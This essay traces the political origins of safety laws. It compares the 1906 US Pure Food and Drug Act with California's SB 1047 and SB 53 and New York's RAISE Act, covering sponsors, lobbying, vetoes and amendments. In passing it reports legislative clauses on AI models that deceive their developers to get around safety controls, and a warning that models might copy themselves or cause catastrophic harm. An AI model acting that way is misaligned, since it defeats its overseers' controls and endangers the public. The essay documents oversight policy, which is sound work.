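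The House had already passed similar bills in each of the two previous Congresses, the second time by 201 to 68, so a large majority there supported the law before Adams published anything in *Collier's*. A small number of powerful opponents in the Senate, led by Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island, had held it up. Aldrich let the 1906 bill come to a vote once he saw that public opinion had changed. The Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, then kept the bill off the calendar, and by early March it looked dead. According to EBSCO, he relented in June after government investigators had confirmed much of what *The Jungle* described, and the House passed the bill by 241 to 17.

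This suggests that the exposés may mainly have made it too embarrassing for two or three leaders to keep blocking a bill that most members were willing to pass, rather than winning over Congress as a whole. Law and Libecap's method would miss much of this effect because they used it to explain how senators voted, not how the bill reached a vote.

### What the winners got

The straight whiskey distillers seemed at first to have won completely. Wiley's bureau ruled that only straight whiskey could be called whiskey (Scheck 2024, *Essays on the Political Economy of Regulation*). In April 1907 the tax authorities ordered producers of several rival kinds of grain spirits to label them "imitation whisky".

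The blenders appealed to the next president, William Howard Taft, who read all the evidence himself. In *Decision on the Meaning of the Term "Whisky"* (1909), he ruled that for a hundred years the word had covered all drinkable spirits made from grain. Whiskey made from neutral spirits, the purest kind of distilled alcohol, made up perhaps 75 per cent of sales, and it contained less of the poisonous by-product fusel oil than straight whiskey did. The dispute was therefore about honest labels, not health. Taft let the blenders call their product whiskey if the label also stated what it was made from, and he reserved "straight whisky" for the distillers.

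Wiley left the government in 1912, and officials with fewer ties to the distillers took over. Law and Libecap found that the law in the end did little to restrict entry to the food and drug markets, so the producers who had backed it didn't get the lasting protection they had hoped for.

Consumers were disappointed too, above all with medicines. The bureau was small, and judges often ruled against it. A 1912 amendment required it to prove intent to defraud to win a conviction over false claims. The bureau never brought patent medicines under control, although they were the original cause of public anger. Food improved more, because the bureau gave manufacturers technical advice and certified the quality of their products, and they had reason to cooperate. Most of these manufacturers were not the ones who had expected to gain from the law.

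Law and Libecap think the Bureau of Chemistry may be the only group that gained a lasting benefit, since the law secured its future. The bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration, but it stayed fairly small and weak until the late 1930s, so even Wiley's victory was partial.

As with the GDPR, who profited from the law would have been a poor guide to who was behind it. An investigator in 1908 would have named the straight distillers, and one in 1920 might have named the food companies that were getting free advice.

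### Recent work on whiskey

Other researchers give the distillers more credit, at least for the whiskey rules. High and Coppin (1988) read Wiley's letters from 1904 to 1906 and found that straight whiskey producers supported his bill and rectifiers opposed it. They argue that both sides used consumers' interests as a slogan. Such letters are better evidence of motive than a regression on state averages, but they come from one man's files and can't show how much the distillers' support helped the bill in the Senate.

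Scheck and Smith (2023), in *Straight Whiskey and Bad Regulation*, asked whether blended whiskey was dangerous enough to justify the law. Campaigners had claimed that the rectifiers who made it commonly added poison. Scheck and Smith found newspaper reports of 25 chemical tests from before the law, and the tests by reputable agencies had detected little or no poison. They also checked nearly 150 recipes in the rectifiers' trade books. People at the time thought most of the dangerous ingredients in these recipes were harmless in small amounts, and some also appeared in household recipe books.

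Scheck and Smith then searched newspapers for whiskey poisonings between 1850 and 1906, and found 52 deaths and 14 other poisonings. One accident in New York caused 22 of the deaths. A barkeeper who served whiskey mixed with kerosene, possibly on purpose, caused another ten. They conclude that special interests drove the whiskey rules from the beginning and that public safety was an excuse.

Their evidence makes the poison story look weak. Newspapers would have missed many deaths, especially slow ones, but a widespread danger should have left more traces. It is less clear that the distillers were therefore responsible, because people can demand protection from a danger they wrongly believe in. Fraud was also a real problem. Taft, who ruled largely in the blenders' favour, wrote that the liquor trade was "disgracefully full of frauds", such as selling a cheap whiskey made in days as aged bourbon.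 Whiskey was only one of many products the act covered, so the distillers' motives can't explain the rules on medicine or meat.

Researchers also disagree about who won. Writing for Econlib in 2025, Smith called Taft's compromise a win for the established distillers, because it reserved the "straight" label for them. Law and Libecap compared the outcome with what the distillers had expected and thought the distillers had lost. Both descriptions are fair, since the distillers had wanted exclusive use of the word "whiskey" and got exclusive use only of "straight."

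### Questions for any safety law

The 1906 case suggests several questions to ask about the origins of a safety law.

- Who was in a position to block it, and why did they stop? A final vote of 63 to 4 reveals much less about this than the years in which leaders kept similar bills from reaching a vote.
- Did legislators differ according to who was organised or employed in their districts? If nearly everyone voted yes, the differences have to come from earlier votes, amendments and absences.
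- What else changed when the public began to pay attention? A new president's support, a weaker text or a split in the industry could each have had the same effect as an exposé.
- Which version did each group want? The Congressional Record (1904) notes a petition from the drug company Eli Lilly in favour of one pure food bill and against another. Recording the company simply as a supporter or an opponent of regulation would lose the most useful part of that.
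- How strong was the evidence of danger when the legislature acted, and who supplied it?
- Who enforces the law, and have the groups that campaigned for it received what they expected?

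## How California's first safety bills were proposed and drafted

Congress considered food and drug bills for 27 years before it passed a general law. California's legislature went from the first outline of an AI safety law to a finished bill in less than a year, and it kept good records of the process.

Scott Wiener, who wrote that outline, represents San Francisco in the state senate. In 2023 he went to a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. Astral Codex Ten quotes a New York Times report that he got the idea for a bill there. The blogger adds that somebody once asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch on the drive to his office, and heard months later that the senator had taken it to heart. Neither account describes voters or companies asking for a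 law.

In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener published the outline as SB 294, an "intent bill", which his office described as a way to start a discussion before the full text exists. Government Technology reported that companies would have to test their models for safety risks and tell the state how they would reduce them. Companies would be liable for foreseeable harm, and the state would build CalCompute, the public computing cluster. MeriTalk quotes Wiener calling the bill "a framework we will fill in" with researchers, industry leaders and security experts.

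Wiener told POLITICO that he wanted to act before it was too late, which legislators had failed to do with social media. Campaigners for SB 53 later made the same comparison.

### What the sponsors brought to SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors, and according to Astral Codex Ten, much of the bill's detail came from them. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted a letter from each sponsor, and the letters cover rather different subjects.

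The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm wrote about catastrophe, citing the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the center had organised and a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had said it was no longer obvious that models more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. Encode Justice listed the bill's safeguards and stressed that leading companies already followed such practices.

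Economic Security California Action wrote about monopoly, complaining that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models, and could offer better prices to the companies they favoured. The bill therefore required cloud providers and model developers to publish their prices and banned them from discriminating between customers. Neither these rules nor CalCompute, the bill's computing cluster, had anything to do with biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group that supported the bill, warned that if CalCompute relied on private donations, the money would probably come from the companies the bill regulated.

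The safety duties used ideas that few legislators would have come up with. In the April 2024 text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after outside experts had modified it. A capability was hazardous if it made certain harms much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

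A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. If an unreasonable risk remained despite these measures, the developer could not start training. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. In dangerous cases, the attorney general could also ask a court to order the model deleted.

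Companies also influenced this text, though only indirectly. Wiener told the committee that the duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers in the industry itself". But none of the largest developers had registered support for the bill.

### Staff and companies change the text

In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of the bill. Its staff had noticed a flaw in how the bill dealt with fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. A developer stayed responsible for modified copies of its model until someone else had trained them with another 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the amount that brought the original model under the bill.

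In their analysis, California State Assembly staff compared the amount of data used to train a model with the amount needed to alter it. According to a leak posted on Twitter, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A stranger could therefore alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as its developer had used to train it. The developer would still have to guarantee the model's safety, which the staff doubted was possible.

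The committee responded by letting a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the thresholds from 2027. It also required audits from 2028 and removed an exemption for models that developers had judged to be safe. None of the three explanations clearly accounts for these changes, which came from legislative staff who found a mistake in a bill that experts had helped write.

Other changes came from outside pressure. An early version also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, the legislature dropped this clause after technology firms and trade associations objected. By June, the bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.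 The note points out that fewer models would meet the second condition as computing became cheaper. One projection put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029, so the bill might soon have covered almost no models trained with about that much computing.

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions, the last two from August 19 and 22. In these, Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division but kept a board to oversee the rules. He also removed the threat of perjury charges and required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The largest fines would apply only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

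Many of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that the company then told Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements.

SB 1047 was still much stricter than the law California has now. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a way to shut a model down before training it. They would also have had to assess the model before release, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

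### The opponents and the votes

Trade associations opposed SB 1047 from the beginning. In a joint letter in May 2024, the software industry group SIIA and other groups argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety (SIIA, 2024). Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google and OpenAI also opposed it. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, sent a letter signed by more than 140 of them.

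Some opponents had no money at stake. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, publicised letters from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. It also had a letter from Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, and London Breed, the city's mayor, also opposed the bill. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), an ideologically mixed coalition argued that the state should not regulate how companies develop models and asked for a veto.

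The bill's best-known supporters were Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and, with reservations, Anthropic. *Support for SB 1047*, a campaign website, also quotes Imbue, a smaller company that thought the bill might one day cover its models.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers. But Google, Meta and OpenAI all campaigned against the bill, and it is unlikely that all three were acting against their own interests.

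The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, which looks like an early count. In the final count, 16 of the Assembly's 80 members did not vote, which has the same effect as voting no because a bill needs 41 votes to pass.

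Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine over the summer, although the bill became weaker. The lobbying may have turned a few of Wiener's colleagues against the bill, but far too few to defeat it there.

Other bills fared worse that session. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* describes a bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harming children, which had won repeated unanimous votes. The Senate's appropriations committee then lowered the fines and made them harder to impose, in amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations, and the bill's author gave up on it for the year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also withdrew a bill against AI discrimination after the Senate cut it back.

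The comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators simply follow the public, since protecting children from social media was surely the more familiar cause. It also doesn't fit the idea that technology companies always get what they want in Sacramento. Wiener's authorship may have been one difference, because he chaired the Senate's budget committee that year and had more to bargain with than most of his colleagues.

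### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence on where the technology was heading. He also thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

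Newsom did not have to invent the argument that SB 1047 covered too few models. In 2025 three trade associations used a similar argument against SB 53, said that it had been their position on SB 1047 too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. They had tactical reasons for saying so, since a bill that covered small companies would have had many more opponents. Even so, Astral Codex Ten goes too far in doubting that anybody in the world thinks SB 1047 covered too few models.

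The blog suggests that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to repay a donor. The investor Ron Conway had helped to organise the technology industry against an attempt to remove Newsom from office in 2021, and had given $200,000 to the campaign to keep him there. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047, but the blog's sources show only that he had access to the governor. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto because, he said, Newsom regarded the technology industry as the "crown jewel" of the state's economy. That would explain the veto without a donor's influence.

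Whatever his motive, Newsom's veto outweighed the 78 votes for the bill in the two chambers. Aldrich and Cannon had similar power in 1906, when they could keep a popular bill from a vote. Anyone who wanted a safety law in California now needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

### The governor's experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of advisers that became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had been one of the bill's most effective critics.

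According to Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, the group drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling. It released a draft in March 2025 and a final report on June 17. The report did not endorse any bill. Its principle was "trust, but verify", meaning that companies could largely decide how to make their models safe but should disclose what they did and let outsiders check it. The group found that evidence of risks from weapons and from loss of control had grown in the three months since the draft.

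Wiener had linked his new bill to Newsom's expert working group five months before the group finished its report. He introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) consists of a single sentence, which declares an intention to pass safeguards for frontier models that may include the group's findings.

He then filled it with the two least disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and the Senate passed this version 37 to 0. Wiener added the provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports on July 8, three weeks after the final report, so the unanimous Senate vote did not cover them. The Assembly's privacy committee made further additions.

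| What the working group advised | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 1047 in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should disclose their safety practices and risk assessments | Publish a safety protocol, and a report with each new model | Write a safety protocol and certify compliance to the state every year |
| Outsiders should evaluate safety | Disclose what access outside testers had and what limits they worked under; yearly audits from 2030 (committee addition) | Audits from 2028 |
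| Developers should report dangerous incidents | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (committee addition) | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection should be able to cover dangers that break no law | Covers reports of catastrophic risk as well as breaches of the bill | Covers reports of breaches of the bill |
| The state should be able to update who is covered | The attorney general may redefine "large developer" | A state division may change the computing thresholds |
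| Thresholds based on the size of the developer are generally undesirable | More than 10^26 operations, and $100 million in annual revenue (committee addition) | More than 10^26 operations, and $100 million in training costs |

SB 53 follows the working group on everything in the table except the last item. The committee added the revenue threshold to spare small start-ups, although the group had warned that a small company can build a risky model. Trade associations later quoted this warning to the legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

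The last column shows that nearly everything the working group recommended already had a counterpart in SB 1047, which the sponsors and Wiener had drafted before the group existed. The main exception is the public report on each new model, whereas SB 1047 had developers send their assessments to the state. SB 53 also has a clause on incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. This clause seems to be the work of AI safety researchers, since it is hard to think of anyone else who would have asked for it.

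The group's influence is clearer in what SB 53 left out. Requirements to disclose and report survived, but the ban on releasing dangerous models, the state board and the identity checks on cloud customers were dropped. A developer no longer needed to be able to shut its model down, and only had to disclose whether it could. Haas noted that politicians can use experts as cover. These experts may also have constrained the governor, because he could hardly veto a bill that followed the advice of a group he had appointed.

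The sponsors also changed. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action stayed, while the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on AI safety legislation, replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. But the campaign kept one of the people who knew the old text best, Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the center's lobbying arm and then moved to Encode.

Just after the veto, Dean Ball feared that safety advocates would join forces with unions and other opponents of technology to demand something much broader. He proposed that they instead break the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. The advocates eventually formed a bigger coalition to support a smaller bill.

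### Counting the supporters and opponents

California's legislative committees list every organisation that has registered a position on a bill. The table below sorts the organisations listed for SB 1047 in June 2024 and SB 53 in September 2025 by type. Groups that would drop their opposition if the legislature amended the bill count as opponents. Encode appears three times on the SB 53 list but counts once.

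| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Supporters** | **39** | **54** |
| AI safety and AI policy groups | 14 | 18 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 8 |
| Children's, parents', youth and education groups | 0 | 11 |
| Privacy, technology-watchdog and other civic groups | 3 | 11 |
| Unions | 1 | 3 |
| Universities and academic centres | 1 | 3 |
| General consumer associations | 0 | 0 |
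| **Opponents** | **21** | **9** |
| Trade and business associations | 19 | 9 |
| Individual companies | 2 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Encode could be counted as a youth group, and a few of the companies have close ties to the safety movement. The table also leaves out the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which would have supported SB 1047 if the legislature had amended it. Still, no reasonable classification would change the main pattern. SB 1047 began as a project of safety groups and small technology companies, and SB 53 ended up with a much wider range of organisations behind it. Safety groups were involved from the start, which is consistent with the claim that they drove the agenda. The parents and most of the unions joined later.

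The totals of registered supporters and opponents mean very little. In April 2024, SB 1047 had 41 supporters and nine opponents. By late August, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate analysis that Pluribus News cites. The June list also omits Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A list of supporters and opponents also gives every name the same weight, so Anthropic counts as much as a little-known start-up. The opponents of SB 1047 included associations of petrol retailers, land title insurers and road barrier suppliers. These groups were unlikely to train frontier models and had probably joined a coalition letter organised by the chamber of commerce. Several of the bill's supporters may have shared the same funders.

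The list also doesn't show why each name is on it. The University of California supported SB 53, which says that CalCompute should be placed at the university if possible. The university may also have cared about safety, but CalCompute would have given it a reason to register even if it didn't.

### Politicians as the prime movers

Perhaps the experts and advocates were less important than they appear, and both bills came mainly from politicians looking for an issue. Wiener published his outline before there was a bill to sponsor. He brought the subject back within four months of the veto and chose a form that Newsom would find hard to reject. He also had ambitions beyond state politics. Astral Codex Ten reports a rumour that Pelosi opposed SB 1047 partly because Wiener might stop her daughter from succeeding her in Congress. In October 2025, a few weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener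 announced that he would run for Pelosi's seat.

Yet SB 1047 was a strange choice if he only wanted a popular cause. It set him against his city's mayor, its most powerful representative in Washington and several of its richest employers and investors. He had taken up unpopular causes before, such as lower penalties for knowingly exposing someone to HIV. Ambition can explain why he wanted a bill that people would notice, but not why he chose catastrophic risk from models that did not yet exist. He seems to have got that idea from the people he met at the salons.

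In Wilson's terms, Wiener was a policy entrepreneur inside the legislature. He spent two years and a good deal of goodwill on the two bills, but he depended on others for much of their content. His outline had named safety tests and liability, but the provisions on hazardous capabilities, safety determinations and modified models came after the sponsors got involved.

The political explanation is more convincing in Newsom's case. He rejected SB 1047, which many experts supported, appointed a group led by one of the bill's critics, and then signed the kind of disclosure law that the group had recommended. Experts supplied the reasons for that law, but Newsom had chosen which experts to ask. If he had chosen Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton instead, they might well have recommended something closer to SB 1047.

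Comparing bills from other states partly tests whether politicians shaped the content themselves. Alex Bores in New York and Daniel Didech in Illinois had different careers and constituencies from Wiener's, so if they had shaped the content, their bills should have differed more from his than they did. But the similarity could also come from copying, since legislators often borrow from one another and SB 1047 was available from February 2024.

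## What was removed from the state laws and what was put back

SB 53 was at its strictest in mid-July 2025. The California Assembly's privacy committee had just toughened the bill and approved it 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Over the next eight weeks, the legislature cut several of the committee's additions and weakened some of Wiener's own provisions. New York's governor did much the same to the RAISE Act that winter. In 2026, Illinois put back the yearly audit, one of the biggest provisions California had removed.

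### SB 53 from July to September 2025

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. An outside auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol and identified any passages too vague to check. The committee said it added the requirement because the governor's expert group had recommended outside evaluation and New York had just passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act.

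The committee was probably wrong about New York. Its staff linked to an early version of the bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a later one, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final act omits the audits in earlier drafts. News reports on what Hochul removed don't mention audits, so the New York legislature probably dropped them before it voted in June.

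The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told Wiener at a hearing that a hundred "seems like a lot". This change appears in the committee's July amendments, although the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that followed both states' bills, dates it to September 5. Finally, the committee exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue, a figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

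The cuts came in two rounds. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills may go on to a vote, released the bill with the first round of amendments on August 29, according to the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the September 2 text no longer lists the audit and gives the revenue threshold as $500 million, so both changes probably date from this round. Most of the other changes seem to date from September 5, when the Assembly amended the bill again, a week before its final vote.

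| Provision | After the July committee | As passed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | From $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the danger and on what the developer knew | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
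| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| A model first crosses its developer's own danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Safety plan | Describes tests and safeguards "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" them |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
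| Who may change the definition of a large developer | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |

The legislature cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million, though the Public Press reported this as a cut to fines in general. Under the July amendments, a developer could owe $10 million only if it knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and only from the second such violation onwards. A developer that forgot to publish a document could owe at most $10,000, and nothing for a first offence if it published the document within 30 days of a warning.

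The final law has a single cap of $1 million for all violations and no grace period. The fine is supposed to depend on how serious the violation is, so the fine for a forgotten document can be much smaller. Even so, the change reduced what companies risked for the worst conduct and increased what they risked for carelessness. In September three trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", so if they had lobbied over the fines, they did not get quite what they wanted.

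The change to incident reports probably matters more. The July text would have required a developer to report the theft of its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, within 15 days. The final law requires this only if somebody has died or been hurt, when the report may come too late to be much use as a warning. A thief who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that the thief could also train away the model's safeguards.

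The clause on models that deceive their developers is an exception because it requires a report even if nobody has been harmed, as long as the deception happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The September text was stricter than the July one in a few places. Under the July text, companies that train frontier models but earn too little to count as large did not have to publish anything. They must now publish basic facts about each model, and large developers must review their safety frameworks every year.

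### Which changes have a known author

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows Wiener telling the committee that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, said the last amendments came from negotiations with both.

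Wiener's spokesman gave the Public Press a longer list of participants: the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had held discussions with TechNet. But when the Public Press asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. Legislative officials also declined to release documents, and California law exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure.

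The best remaining evidence is a long letter from the state chamber of commerce and other trade groups, which the committee printed in July. The legislature granted many of the groups' requests. It dropped the requirement for specific detail and limited catastrophes to single incidents, whereas the bill had also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". It excluded information that is already public, let developers reuse the reports they already publish alongside new models, and removed the attorney general's power to decide who is covered.

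The legislature refused other requests that the trade groups made in the same letter. They had wanted 60 days to correct violations, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and a law based on how dangerous a model is rather than how large its developer is. In September they thanked Wiener for the changes but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat any company that followed certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The final law lets the state designate federal rules for this purpose if they are at least as strict as California's, but not international frameworks.

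It is much harder to say who asked for the cuts that critics minded most. In the letters the committee printed, nobody asks the legislature to drop audits, lower the top fine or limit reports of stolen model weights to cases of injury. This is weak evidence that nobody asked, because the trade groups wrote their July letter about a text that did not yet contain audits or specific fines. A machine-written summary of DiFeliciantonio's *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (2025), a Politico report, attributes the removal of the audits and the higher revenue threshold to large companies and venture capital groups, which it does not name.

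If the summary is right about the threshold, investors probably cared about it more than the large companies did. The Public Press counted only five companies that the final law covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. All five have revenues in the billions, so raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million made no difference to them. It could matter a great deal to a venture capital firm with a stake in a growing start-up.

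The removal of contractors most closely matches a documented request, but the legislature went further than the trade groups had asked. The groups objected to calling contractors "employees" because they feared it might confuse contractors' legal status elsewhere, and they suggested a new term, "covered person", for both employees and contractors. The legislature adopted "covered employee" and left contractors out. As the committee pointed out, the law therefore doesn't protect outside specialists whom a company hires to attack or audit its models, although they are well placed to notice a danger.

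Anthropic was on the committee's list of supporters in September but not in July. Its letter praised the bill for relying on disclosure and exempting smaller companies, and did not mention audits. Anthropic had spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. It may have waited for the cuts before endorsing the bill, or it may have taken two months to decide. No public record shows that it asked for the audits to be removed.

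The Assembly passed the final text by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Before the Assembly vote, Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice-chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he said he could not speak for them.

### The RAISE Act after it passed

New York's legislature passed a strict bill in June 2025, and the governor rewrote it. A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill, and can refuse to sign unless the legislature promises to change the law afterwards. The two sides negotiate these changes, called chapter amendments, in private.

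Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the RAISE Act with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, but the legislators would not accept it. After a stalemate, the two sides agreed on a version that kept most of SB 53's text.

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
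|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a developer's size | Cost of computing | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
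| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The new size test exempts some companies that the June bill would have covered, because many developers raise billions from investors long before they have much revenue. City & State notes that Chinese AI companies also tend to earn less than American ones.

The sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, won back several smaller provisions. The 72-hour deadline starts when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, even if the developer is not yet certain. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. A developer must explain how it "handles" risks, while California's law requires it to explain how it "approaches" them. It must also describe its measures "in detail". California's trade groups had got the word "detail" removed from SB 53 only months earlier.

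Even a report filed within the 72-hour deadline will often come too late to prevent the harm, because in most of the incidents a company must now report, somebody has already been hurt. Gounardes's spokesman said the sponsors had written the original clause on stolen weights to close a loophole in California's law. The final deal adopted California's definition of an incident, so New York's law now has the same loophole.

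In her signing memo, Hochul asked for "certain clarifications" about what companies would have to report, but the changes amounted to a complete rewrite. In public she said that New York was setting the national standard. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on California's approach, and "we could not get them to see our point of view". He accepted the deal as a first step, saying that the battle over AI safety was only beginning. Bores said the act proved that SB 53 was not the ceiling, as some in the industry had claimed. Both sponsors had good reason to call the result a victory, since Hochul would probably have vetoed the bill otherwise.

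The sponsors introduced the agreed amendments in early January. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* (2026) confirm that Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026. The Public Press had reported that the original act would take effect if she did not sign them by March 19. If that was correct, the stricter original act was in force for about a week.

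### Why Hochul copied California

While Hochul was deciding on the RAISE Act, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen's firm, spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements against it and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that it would destroy jobs. Gounardes said he felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Hochul travelled to San Francisco to raise money for her re-election, with help from Julie Samuels, the president of the industry group Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, the investor whom Astral Codex Ten had linked to Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

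But supporters of the act gave Hochul money too. In October, Bores co-hosted a dinner for her with AI experts and software engineers that raised nearly $250,000. The Public Press, which summarises New York Times reports on both events, gives no total for the San Francisco trip. Donations may have helped both sides get a hearing, but they do not show whose argument persuaded her.

Hochul might have copied California's law even without pressure from donors. Companies that operate in both states would rather follow one set of rules, and a second state with the same law makes it harder to complain about a patchwork of state rules. That complaint mattered in December 2025 because President Trump had issued his order against state AI laws eight days before she signed New York's bill.

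A wish for uniform rules explains the shared definitions well, but not the fines. Cutting the fines by 90 per cent made the law cheaper to break, but a company can follow the same procedures in both states whether New York's maximum is $1 million or $10 million. Hochul most likely made the cut to satisfy the companies or their investors, although no published document shows that any of them asked for the $1 million figure. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act after she signed it.

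### How well the newspaper's figures hold up

The Public Press compared the New York amendment with SB 53 and found that the provisions carried over from California matched the original by about 95 per cent. It does not explain how it measured the match, but the figure is plausible because the two laws share their main definitions and thresholds. The figure does not cover the rest of the amendment, which includes the provisions that create the new office and set the 72-hour deadline. The whole amendment runs to 455 lines, more than twice the length of the act it replaced.

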